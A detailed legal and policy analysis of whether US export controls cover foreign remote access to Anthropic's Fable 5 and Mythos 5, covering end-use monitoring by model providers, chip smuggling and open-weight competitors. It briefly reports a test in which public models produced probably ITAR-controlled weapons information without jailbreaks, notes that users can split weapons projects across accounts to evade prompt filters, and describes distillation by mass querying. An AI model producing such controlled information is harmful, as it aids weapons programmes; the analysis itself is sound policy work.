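An "is informed" letter can require a licence for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, but it cannot make any other activity count as one of these. If Anthropic is not exporting anything when a hospital in Norway queries Fable 5, the powers that the Commerce Department used in June do not apply to the hospital, however dangerous the model is.

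Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the model's weights, the answers it produces, and access to the running model. Current rules fairly clearly cover the weights, and they cover some of the answers. The June order restricted access itself, which the rules probably do not cover, though no court appears to have decided the question.

### What counts as an export

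The US definition of an export, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, includes "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which applies to the hospital in Norway. It also includes a deemed export to a foreign person inside the country, which applies to a Canadian in Ohio on a work visa.

Deemed exports do not include object code, which computers run and people mostly cannot read, unlike the source code programmers write. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in Ohio a program in object code without making a deemed export, but emailing the same program to Norway is an export.

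According to *§ 734.15 Release*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a release happens when an inspection reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) added that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Three commenters wanted clearer wording on this point. BIS replied that the intent was already clear, so the statement appears in its explanation of the rule and not in the regulation.

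In the same document, BIS defined technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. It also wrote that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. One is section 744.6, which covers US persons' support for weapons programmes and military intelligence, and the other concerns servicing an item involved in a violation.

On an ordinary reading, these definitions give the following results:

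| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Norway | Yes |
| A Canadian employee on a work visa examines the weights in California | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A hospital in Norway opens an account but never uses it | No |
| The hospital asks for a summary of a published medical paper | Probably not |
| An engineer abroad obtains an unpublished method for making a listed radar part | Probably, because the answer contains technology |

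### The weights

A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government, and that the control would make it harder for American developers to recruit abroad.

Even for employees, whether access to weights is a deemed export depends on how the law classifies them. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated weights as technology in the 2025 rule that put them on the control list, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. If a court decided that they were closer to object code, a foreign employee in California could handle them without a deemed export.

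### The answers

The radar engineer's case does not depend on the weights. Just Security argues that a model's answers can clearly be subject to export controls, because the definitions depend on what the information is, not on whether a person or a machine produced it.

The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the ITAR, the State Department's export rules for military technology, to test whether public AI models would produce controlled information. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control for at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the results don't show whether the information would work in practice.

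Just Security treats the company that runs the model as the exporter, because that company decides who has access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The exemption for published information covers much of what models produce. But a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a reply to one customer is not a publication.

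Rozenshtein thinks this theory arguably covers answers that help with cyberattacks, because some hacking tools are themselves subject to the EAR. The theory is the government's best argument that something controlled crosses the border when a foreigner uses a model.

But the argument covers far less than the June order did. A contract clause drafted by Fable 5 is not technology, because nobody needs it to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Even an answer that is technology usually needs no licence if the control list does not describe it. The Harvard Law Review adds that the Commerce Department's letter named two models but no particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers might help someone make. Until a model produces an answer, users have at most potential access to it.

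The government could reply that it had to block everything because nobody can tell in time which answers are restricted. Just Security offers some support for this, noting that classifying a piece of technical information can take an expert hours and that the result depends on who receives it and where. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. A model answering an anonymous user can't reliably check any of this.

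But if this problem justifies blocking Fable 5, it also justifies blocking the models from all four developers in the test. Just Security considers blanket restrictions unworkable and recommends that officials concentrate on the most sensitive fields. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified only as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters were not good enough. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

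### Access to the running model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered similar services, in the opinions Wiley cited about data centres. BIS (2009) answered a question about companies that let customers store data or run "pre-determined programs using data provided by the customer". Running such a program resembles using a chatbot, where the customer supplies text and the company's program processes it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is not by itself an export.

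A company then asked BIS about software that customers use entirely online, without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, read the resulting opinion, BIS's third on cloud computing, as completing its explanation of how providers can serve customers abroad without a licence. Providers must not export controlled software or technology in the process, so the opinions leave room for controlling a dangerous answer from a model.

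The Harvard Law Review applies the same reasoning to Fable 5. A user sends a prompt and receives a reply but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so the Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release.

Some lawyers have found BIS's position artificial. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observes that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were on their own computer. The blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) had already questioned the 2009 reasoning that only the customer of a cloud service, not the provider, can be an exporter. If the purpose of a control is to deny someone an ability, it matters little where the program runs. This is a good reason to change the definition of an export, but it does not show that the current definition covers remote use.

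The law firm Steptoe took the opposite view in a note on the June order. It wrote that once a model is under export control, providing it to a foreign national abroad is an export, and giving a foreign national access to it inside the United States is a deemed export. But this assumes that giving access to a model is the same as providing the model, which is the point in dispute.

### Copying a model by questioning it

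The government can also argue that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory could distil Fable 5 by training its own model on Fable 5's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss this danger, because it has often warned that foreign developers, including DeepSeek, have extracted its models' abilities in this way.

The Harvard Law Review offers two replies. The first is that a user who could distil a model but has not done so has only potential access. The second is that giving a foreign person object code in the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The second reply applies only within the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. But customers abroad do not receive Fable 5's code in any form.

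If someone did distil the model, the government could argue that the model's technology had actually been revealed. But BIS wrote in 2016 that when a hacker takes technology from a database, the hacker, not the unwitting owner, causes the release. A laboratory that secretly copied Fable 5 would be in a similar position to the hacker, unless Anthropic knew about the copying. The theory therefore supports action against suspicious accounts that send very large numbers of questions, but not against a hospital that sends a few dozen a day.

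The rule on sharing passwords and other "access information" does not appear to cover a Fable 5 login. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarises section 734.19, a company may need a licence to hand over access information if it knows that this will lead to an unlicensed release. Object code counts for this purpose, so the exclusion for deemed exports would not help Anthropic. But BIS defines access information as something that unlocks encrypted technology or software, such as a decryption key. A Fable 5 login lets a customer query the model but does not unlock the weights.

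### Military intelligence and all foreign persons

Even if a court accepted that remote access to a model is an export, the government would still have to explain how section 744.22, which covers military intelligence in certain countries, could support a licence requirement for every foreign person.

Its best argument is the risk of diversion, since any account might belong to a front for an intelligence service. This is plausible for customers Anthropic had not identified, but much less so for the company's own foreign employees or for the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

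Past practice does not help the government much either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. It notes that the Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to chip companies, but those letters concerned sales to specific counterparties.

BIS could have avoided the dispute over what an export is by using section 744.6, one of the two provisions of the EAR that control services. BIS could have told Anthropic that it needed a licence for any service that could involve support for the listed intelligence agencies. That requirement would have applied to remote use, but it would not have justified cutting off the Norwegian hospital.

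Section 4817, on emerging technologies, solves the problem of breadth because its controls depend on the technology, not the user. But even apart from the missing public comment process, its interim controls apply only to exports and transfers. The Harvard Law Review finds that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access is an export, even if the models are controlled technology. Citing both sections therefore does not establish that remote use is an export.

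Sanctions law covers services more clearly. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Treasury Department already restricts certain cloud-based services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review, however, IEEPA is a weaker basis for the order. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter, and the existing emergency order on information technology deals with imports and foreign adversaries. IEEPA also bars the government from restricting "informational materials", a limit absent from the EAR.

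### Published material and free speech

The EAR have their own exclusion for published technology and software, which the Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. BIS treats software as published when the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Anyone could use Fable 5 after its release, but nobody outside the company could download or share a copy. Claiming that the model was published would also contradict Anthropic's better argument, that it exported nothing because users never received the model. The defence is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

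Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued the government in June, argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. If that is right, it would be a serious obstacle to an order under IEEPA. But the letter relied on export control law, so Legion must show either that the government actually used IEEPA or that the same protection applies under export control law.

A direct challenge under the First Amendment would not depend on that limit. Customers could argue that the order stopped them from receiving lawful information and made no distinction between attack code and help with a contract. The government would probably answer that it was restricting a tool because of what the tool can do, not because of any opinion in its output. The encryption rulings offer some support to both sides, but they concerned code that people wanted to publish, so it is less certain how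 they apply to answers that a company's software generates for paying customers.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion, an American company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June it filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington, asking the judge to set aside the order. It said it would also ask for the order to be put on hold while the case continued. The Next Web quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because the company could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

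MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion relies on its contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion also disputes that using a model online is an export. The object code exclusion does not help Legion's Canadian developers, because they are abroad. Legion's stronger argument is that only prompts and answers cross the border.

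Whatever the merits of its case, Legion may have to show that the department acted wholly outside its powers, because ECRA rules out review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts rarely accept such claims unless the agency's error is clear, and an error may not count as clear if lawyers disagree on the question.

The other obstacle is that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case when there is nothing left for them to stop. They sometimes make an exception if the defendant could easily resume what it was doing, and the department could send another letter at any time. No court appears to have ruled on the order's legality by early December 2026. Anthropic is not a party to the case.

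### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed five months before the order, would amend ECRA to extend export control authority to cloud computing services, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had no need to act. But the House committee on China presented the bill as a clarification that cloud computing is already subject to export control law. Either reading would carry little weight in court, because a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018.

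Members of Congress wrote the bill mainly with chips in mind. Experts consulted by the institute thought limits on remote use would be quite feasible for data centres overseas, because officials can attach conditions to the export of the chips. They saw harder legal questions for data centres inside the United States, because the hardware there is not exported. A model that runs on American servers raises the same difficulty.

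The bill covers remote access only to items that export law already controls, so it would not automatically control every AI model. BIS has removed its only list entry for model weights. To restrict foreign use of a new model, BIS would still have to list it or send a letter. The bill would then make clear that remote access can need a licence, which the June order did not.

The Senate appears not to have passed the bill by early December. On 26 June John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that the act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The sponsors described remote access to chips as a major loophole in export controls, two weeks after the department restricted remote access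 to Anthropic's models.

### What would settle the question

A court could decide whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. But a judge who found that section 744.22 could not support such a broad order would not need to answer that question. Developers may also prefer to negotiate. Anthropic recovered both models in 18 days, faster than most lawsuits produce a ruling, and defying the letter would have risked criminal penalties.

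A statute would be more secure. Congress could state that remote access to specified models is an export, or that BIS may license it as a service. Congress would also need to decide which users and dangers justify a restriction, because defining access as an export would by itself give officials power over every foreign customer.

BIS could act fastest, by amending its definitions of export and release, but it has not done so. The rule on remote access that BIS issued in November controls the supply and use of chips, so it does not settle whether remote use of a model is an export. BIS would not have to invite comments before changing its definitions, but a new definition would have to fit within ECRA. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have interpreted such statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. BIS could more safely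 confirm that its cloud computing opinions apply to AI models, and then explain when a model's answer counts as controlled technology and what a developer must do to prevent such answers.

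## Whether suppliers can spot prohibited uses and whether the controls work

Even if remote use of a model were legally an export, a missile design bureau could keep using an American model until somebody noticed what it was doing. Officials rarely see a transaction before a company applies for a licence, so a control based on use relies heavily on suppliers, and its success depends on what they can see. Governments also have several years of experience controlling goods and chips, though their records are more informative about some controls than others.

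### What an exporter of goods can check

The Wassenaar Arrangement publishes 35 advisory questions for industry, which give a good idea of what a seller of goods can find out. Of these, 17 concern the customer and the intended use. The others deal with the product, the shipment, and the payment and contract.

When a trading company wants a filament-winding machine for making gas cylinders, the manufacturer can look the company up in public sources and consider whether the machine is more capable than cylinders require. It can suggest a cheaper model and see whether the buyer has a sensible reason for refusing. Later it may notice that the buyer declines routine training, orders too many spare parts, or wants the machine installed at a site with tight security. These checks work because the machine has a limited number of plausible uses and must be delivered to a physical location.

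But many honest customers raise the same suspicions. The questions also cover whether the product is new to the market, whether it outperforms established competitors, and whether the customer is new or the stated end user is a distributor. A start-up making its first foreign sale through a distributor could answer yes to all four. A front company with a real workshop and a well-prepared engineer might raise fewer doubts.

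### What a model provider can see

Some of these checks carry over to a model that customers use over the internet, but several do not.

| What the supplier wants to know | Maker of the winding machine | Provider of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product suit the customer's business? | It can compare the machine with the buyer's factory | A general-purpose model suits almost any business |
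| Is the product too capable for the stated use? | It can compare the specifications with those of a gas cylinder | Many customers use the best model for simple tasks |
| Who is paying? | It sees the payment | It sees the payment, but employers and resellers often pay for other people |
| Where is the product going? | It has a delivery address and may visit | It sees a network address, which the user can disguise |
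| Does the quantity make sense? | It sees the order | It sees the number of requests |
| What does the customer do with the product? | It usually cannot tell after delivery | It can examine the prompts and answers |

The last row shows a large advantage for the provider. The machine's manufacturer has to guess from the dimensions whether the buyer wants to wind rocket motor casings. If the missile bureau asks a model to calculate the pressure in a casing, the request itself is evidence of that use. The provider can also close the account the same day, whereas the manufacturer can't take back the machine. A sudden rise in requests may reveal that a laboratory is training its own model on the answers.

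However, providers cannot reliably tell a user's purpose from prompts. A bank's security team and a foreign intelligence service may use the same words to ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of software. A careful user can divide a weapons project into tasks that look harmless and spread them over several accounts. A reseller, such as a software company that builds a product on a model, may also send requests from thousands of customers whom the provider has never identified. In June 2026, Anthropic could not establish its users' nationality.

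A developer cannot do any of this monitoring once it has published a model's weights, because it then cannot see the prompts or how many copies exist. Suppliers can therefore more easily enforce an end-use control on a hosted model than on a machine tool, but they cannot enforce one on open weights.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the misuse it looks for is rare. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose 10 million accounts use a public model, and 100 of them belong to people working for a foreign weapons programme. A filter recognises 99% of those accounts from their prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

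Correct alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

Share of alarms that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each alarm, the work takes about 50,000 hours, or a year for 28 people. The provider could instead close every flagged account, but it would cut off almost 100,000 harmless customers to stop 99 dangerous ones.

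Catching the hundredth dangerous account would barely change these figures, so the provider needs fewer false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless accounts. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, using both would leave 98 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 9% would be correct. In practice, both checks would often wrongly flag the same accounts, such as those of security researchers who spend all day looking for software flaws.

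Now suppose the provider uses the same filter but offers the model only to 1,000 organisations whose identity and business it has checked, and that one front company has passed the checks.

| | Open to the public | Vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Accounts misusing the model | 100 | 1 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | About 1 |
| False alarms | 99,999 | About 10 |
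| Share of alarms that are correct | About 0.1% | About 9% |
| Review time at half an hour each | About 50,000 hours | Less than 6 hours |

The 9% depends on the assumption that one front company got through the vetting. If none did, every alarm would be false. The small number of alarms is the more dependable gain. The provider would know whom to call, and it could spend a full week on each alarm, including calling the customer and visiting its offices, and still finish in about 440 hours.

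This arithmetic supports releasing the most dangerous models in stages, as Chris McGuire proposes, rather than releasing them publicly and expecting the provider to find a few dangerous users. But it holds only if misuse is rare. If one account in 100 were misusing the model, half the alarms from the same filter would be correct. The table also leaves out the nearly 10 million harmless users who lose access under vetting.

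### Licences and refusals in the EU

The EU publishes some of the most detailed official statistics on export controls for unlisted items. The European Commission released the latest figures, which cover 2024, in June 2026. The national figures add up to 161 licences for unlisted items, worth about €263 million. Member states issued 18,549 ordinary individual export licences in the same year, about 115 for each licence for an unlisted item. These licence counts do not show how often the controls stopped a dangerous sale.

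The same report puts individual licences for "other/non-listed items" at a much larger €3.2 billion. Nearly all of this appears to come from licences under national control measures, chiefly in France (about €2.0 billion) and Spain (about €0.9 billion), rather than from the EU's catch-all.

The totals also vary oddly between countries. The Czech Republic issued 48 licences for unlisted items and Latvia issued 22. Germany, which issued more ordinary individual licences than any other member state, reported none for unlisted items. German officials may have had no such cases, refused the licences, persuaded exporters to drop the sales, or counted the cases under another heading.

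One comparison gives slight support to stricter duties on exporters. The 16 member states that require a licence when an exporter merely suspects a prohibited use issued 112 of the 161 licences. The other 11 issued 49, although they include Germany, France and Spain. This difference is consistent with a stricter duty bringing more sales to officials' attention. However, the Czech Republic and Latvia account for 70 of the 112, while Austria and Romania have the rule and issued none. The count of 16 comes from the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), which gives the rules as of May, and some states may have changed theirs since 2024.

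Refusals are even harder to interpret. Member states refused 487 applications in 2024, worth €0.2 billion or 0.01% of the EU's exports of goods to the rest of the world. The European Commission's report does not separate listed from unlisted items, so it cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate for the catch-all. Even a separate figure would leave out the most important cases. If officials warn a company and it abandons the sale, there may be neither a licence nor a refusal. The same is true if a company never notices that its customer makes missiles. There could therefore be no refusals whether the control works perfectly or fails completely.

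The figures on surveillance technology have the same weakness. Companies applied for 320 licences in 2024, mostly for systems that intercept telecommunications. Governments issued 293 licences and refused 13, whereas in 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20. The 2024 applications covered 71 destinations, including Egypt and Turkmenistan. Researchers had linked both countries' governments to the phone-hacking software FinFisher. The report does not show which destinations governments refused. Its breakdown by type of product covers 312 of the applications and has no row for unlisted products, so the number of cases that fell under the Article 5 catch-all is unknown.

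Reported infringements of all the EU's dual-use rules rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties rose from 122 to 144. Companies may have broken the rules more often, or officials may have got better at catching them. The statistics show that the catch-all adds few licences to those the control list already requires, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it prevents prohibited uses.

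### Russia since 2022

The war in Ukraine tested catch-all controls on a much larger scale. The EU has had an arms embargo on Russia since 2014, so its catch-all already applied to unlisted goods meant for military end-use there.

After the full-scale invasion in February 2022, governments banned the sale of long lists of goods to Russia instead of relying on this power. The lists included many goods they had not previously controlled, so exporters no longer had to work out what a Russian customer wanted them for. According to *A Tale of Two Systems* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2024), enforcing these bans became the main focus of American and European export controls. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan also drew up a common list of high-priority goods, identified by customs code. Most are electronics and other components of the kinds Russia uses in its weapons.

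The European Commission reports that the EU extended its bans during 2024 based on information from the battlefield. The EU also named organisations inside and outside Russia with links to the Russian arms industry. A coalition of 39 members, including all the EU states, has adopted substantially similar controls.

Lists had practical advantages here. A company that sells ordinary microchips to a distributor in a third country usually doesn't know who will buy them next, so a duty that depends on its awareness may never arise. Lists also give customs officers a code they can check on a form, whereas they can't check a buyer's intentions. This is fairly strong evidence that a catch-all is not enough when an army buys ordinary goods in large quantities through distributors.

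The Russian case is weaker evidence about frontier AI. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they deal with many of their customers directly. No one files a customs form for a model's answer. Governments also wanted to cut off supplies to Russia's whole war industry, whereas a catch-all control normally targets particular buyers or programmes.

Even with the lists, exporters had to examine their customers. Once a shipment to Russia was clearly illegal, buyers had a reason to use intermediaries in other countries, so exporters again had to judge whether a customer was genuine. In September 2024, more than two and a half years after the invasion, the Commission published G7 guidance on recognising Russian attempts to evade the controls.

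### AI chips diverted to China

Suppliers of AI chips face the same problem. The most advanced chips are on the US control list, so sellers know that exporting them to China requires a licence. Chip smuggling is therefore poor evidence about catch-all controls, but better evidence about whether suppliers and officials can identify the real customer, which every end-use control requires.

US prosecutors have brought at least four major chip-smuggling cases since November 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a company buys the chips, false paperwork hides the real customer, and the goods travel through Southeast Asia.

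| Case | What prosecutors describe | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | A company with an estate agent's name exported chips through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips, and $3.89 million in payments from China |
| Hao Global, Texas | A shell company shipped chips under labels such as "adapter modules" | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported |
| Super Micro, California | People linked to the server maker sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that passed many of them on | $2.5 billion of sales, with at least $510 million of servers sent on to China |
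| Earthmade Computer, California | A reseller sent servers through Kuala Lumpur | About $300 million of servers |

Dennis adds the cases up to roughly $974 million, but the total mixes payments received with the value of goods, some of which were never exported. Much of it also rests on allegations that no court has yet tested.

Wassenaar's questions might have raised doubts about the first two companies, because an estate agency has no obvious need for AI chips and Hao Global had almost no assets. They would have been little use in the Super Micro case. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that the accused included a co-founder of the company. According to the indictment, which CFO Dive summarises, the defendants deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff by setting out thousands of dummy servers for them to inspect. Someone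 also allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers from one machine to another to get past a Commerce Department inspection. If the allegations are true, neither the company's staff nor government inspectors could reliably verify even whether a server was still in the building.

Officials put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company well before prosecutors announced the charges, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. This suggests that officials can stop a supplier's shipments once they have identified a suspicious customer, though by then the company had already received many servers.

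Prosecutions reveal only detected smuggling, so Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the total by the end of 2025. The first starts with cases from indictments and news reports, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips). Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gives a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the quantity each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

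The result depends heavily on how much smuggling the known cases represent. Each chip in a known case stands for 1.25 smuggled chips if investigators and journalists find 80% of the smuggling, and for ten if they find 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the count. The Megaspeed figure comes from press reports that the company had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could later find at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

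Epoch AI also treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors charged another defendant in the Super Micro case on 8 December 2026 and alleged that the group had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. This allegation strengthens the suspicion about Megaspeed, but it also means Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

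Other research points in the same direction:

- The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the two estimates are not independent.
- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit.
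- C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, mostly at institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry. These numbers are small, but they come from trade and procurement records and not from a model.

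Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of what it estimates China has in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would make the smuggled share about 24%.

The evidence strongly suggests that well-funded buyers can get past suppliers' checks even when the goods are on a list and inspectors can count them. But the controls at least make computing power more expensive, since smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. China also bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, and would presumably have bought many of the better chips if it could have done so legally.

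A group that can set up a company to buy servers can also set one up to open an account with a provider of hosted models, at far lower cost. But a provider that discovers the deception can end the customer's access at once, while nobody can retrieve servers from China.

### Delay, caution and the cost of checking

There is less evidence on the burden the controls impose than on smuggling. Companies seem to worry more about delays than refusals. Bauer and Bromley (2016) concluded this from data collected for the Commission in *The Dual-Use Export Control Policy Review*, and suggested that governments set targets for processing routine applications. Their paper is ten years old, and 19 member states now have electronic licensing systems, which may have reduced the delays. It is hard to tell whether they have, because none of the Commission's 19 tables for 2024 covers processing times.

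Staffing affects licensing delays. The British licensing authority cut its staff from 146 to 115 between 2003 and 2006 and made further cuts after 2008, though the government maintained that it was meeting its targets. In 2024 the EU's member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering dual-use controls, or about 15 per country. A catch-all case probably takes longer than a routine one, since an official has to investigate the buyer as well as read the specifications.

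Compliance is probably harder for small exporters, relative to their size. The Wassenaar Arrangement recommends that companies appoint a senior export control officer, screen every customer and use, train their staff, keep records and review the system regularly. It suggests that someone outside the sales department do the review. A manufacturer with 5,000 employees can spread this work over thousands of orders, but one with 12 may have nobody outside sales who understands the products. The guidelines are voluntary, and companies can adapt them to their size. Even so, a small company is more likely to miss a warning sign if it skips the checks, and if it has to do them all, it may decide that a doubtful foreign order isn't worth the trouble.

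Nobody seems to have measured how much lawful trade companies refuse for this reason. The Commission does not count abandoned sales, and companies have little reason to publicise them. The clearest example in AI is Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026, which also cut off American users whom the order did not cover. The shutdown supports the complaint that uncertain suppliers stop more than the law requires, but it was one company's response to an emergency order and is weak evidence of how suppliers behave under ordinary end-use controls.

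Better enforcement would cost governments money too. Dennis argues that the agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling has only a fraction of the money that smugglers move, and BIS asked Congress for a larger enforcement budget in July. C4ADS recommends checking end users after the sale and working more closely with governments in the region. Both would help with servers if inspectors test the machines as well as read the labels. For hosted models, inspectors would have to examine how a provider vets its customers and handles its alarms, which requires different skills and access to confidential prompts.

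## Whether several countries could control frontier models together

Even a supplier that catches every prohibited customer can only block access to its own models. A missile design bureau that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one and run it where no provider sees its prompts. The effect of controlling one country's models therefore depends on how good the alternatives are and how soon they appear.

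### The gap between closed and open models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmarks and found the date on which a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the leaders were:

| Model | Maker | Weights | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
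| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | Closed | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Open since 4 November | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | Open since 1 December | 323 | 177 |

Few people could run the Chinese model at home. It has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. A military laboratory or a company that rents chips could manage that.

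The 93-day figure may understate the gap because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. Open models may also do better on tests that their makers could see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put them four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

The June 2026 order was mainly about hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, one of the two models in the order. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, which is within the gap of four to seven months that AISI had estimated in July. Barry's *Open-weight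 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer gap for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but its comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

A model that far behind can still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

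If the Commerce Department had never withdrawn the June order, foreigners would have gone without the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 for about five months. From 4 November, anyone with enough chips could have got similar abilities from Moonshot. After that, the order would mainly have pushed foreign users from a service that Anthropic monitors to an unmonitored model.

Officials could answer that American developers have since released better models. They could add that a new order for each generation would preserve a lead of several months, giving software makers with access time to fix flaws. If Chris McGuire is right that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research, denying them access might also lengthen the lead.

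American companies can undercut such a policy too. Less than six months after the government shut foreigners out of Fable 5, Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo, which foreigners could get because US rules generally exempt published software. Ergo's general score is similar to Fable 5's at release, though Ergo may be weaker at hacking.

### A European developer and a military laboratory

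Other governments already have laws they could apply to models. Suppose a French company has trained a frontier model that is not on the EU's control list, Annex I, and has kept the weights private. A military laboratory outside the EU asks for a copy.

Sending the copy would almost certainly be an export. The European Union regulation covers software and technology that a company transmits electronically, or makes available in electronic form, to anyone outside the EU. It does not mention model weights, but it is hard to see what they are if they are neither software nor technology. Whether Article 4, the general catch-all, applies depends on the country and on what the laboratory wants to do:

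| Intended use | Country under an arms embargo | Country under no embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a nerve agent | Covered | Covered |
| Guiding an armed drone, with the model installed on board | Covered, as incorporation into a military item | Not covered |
| Designing an armed drone on the laboratory's computers | Unclear | Not covered |
| Translating foreign newspapers | Not covered | Not covered |

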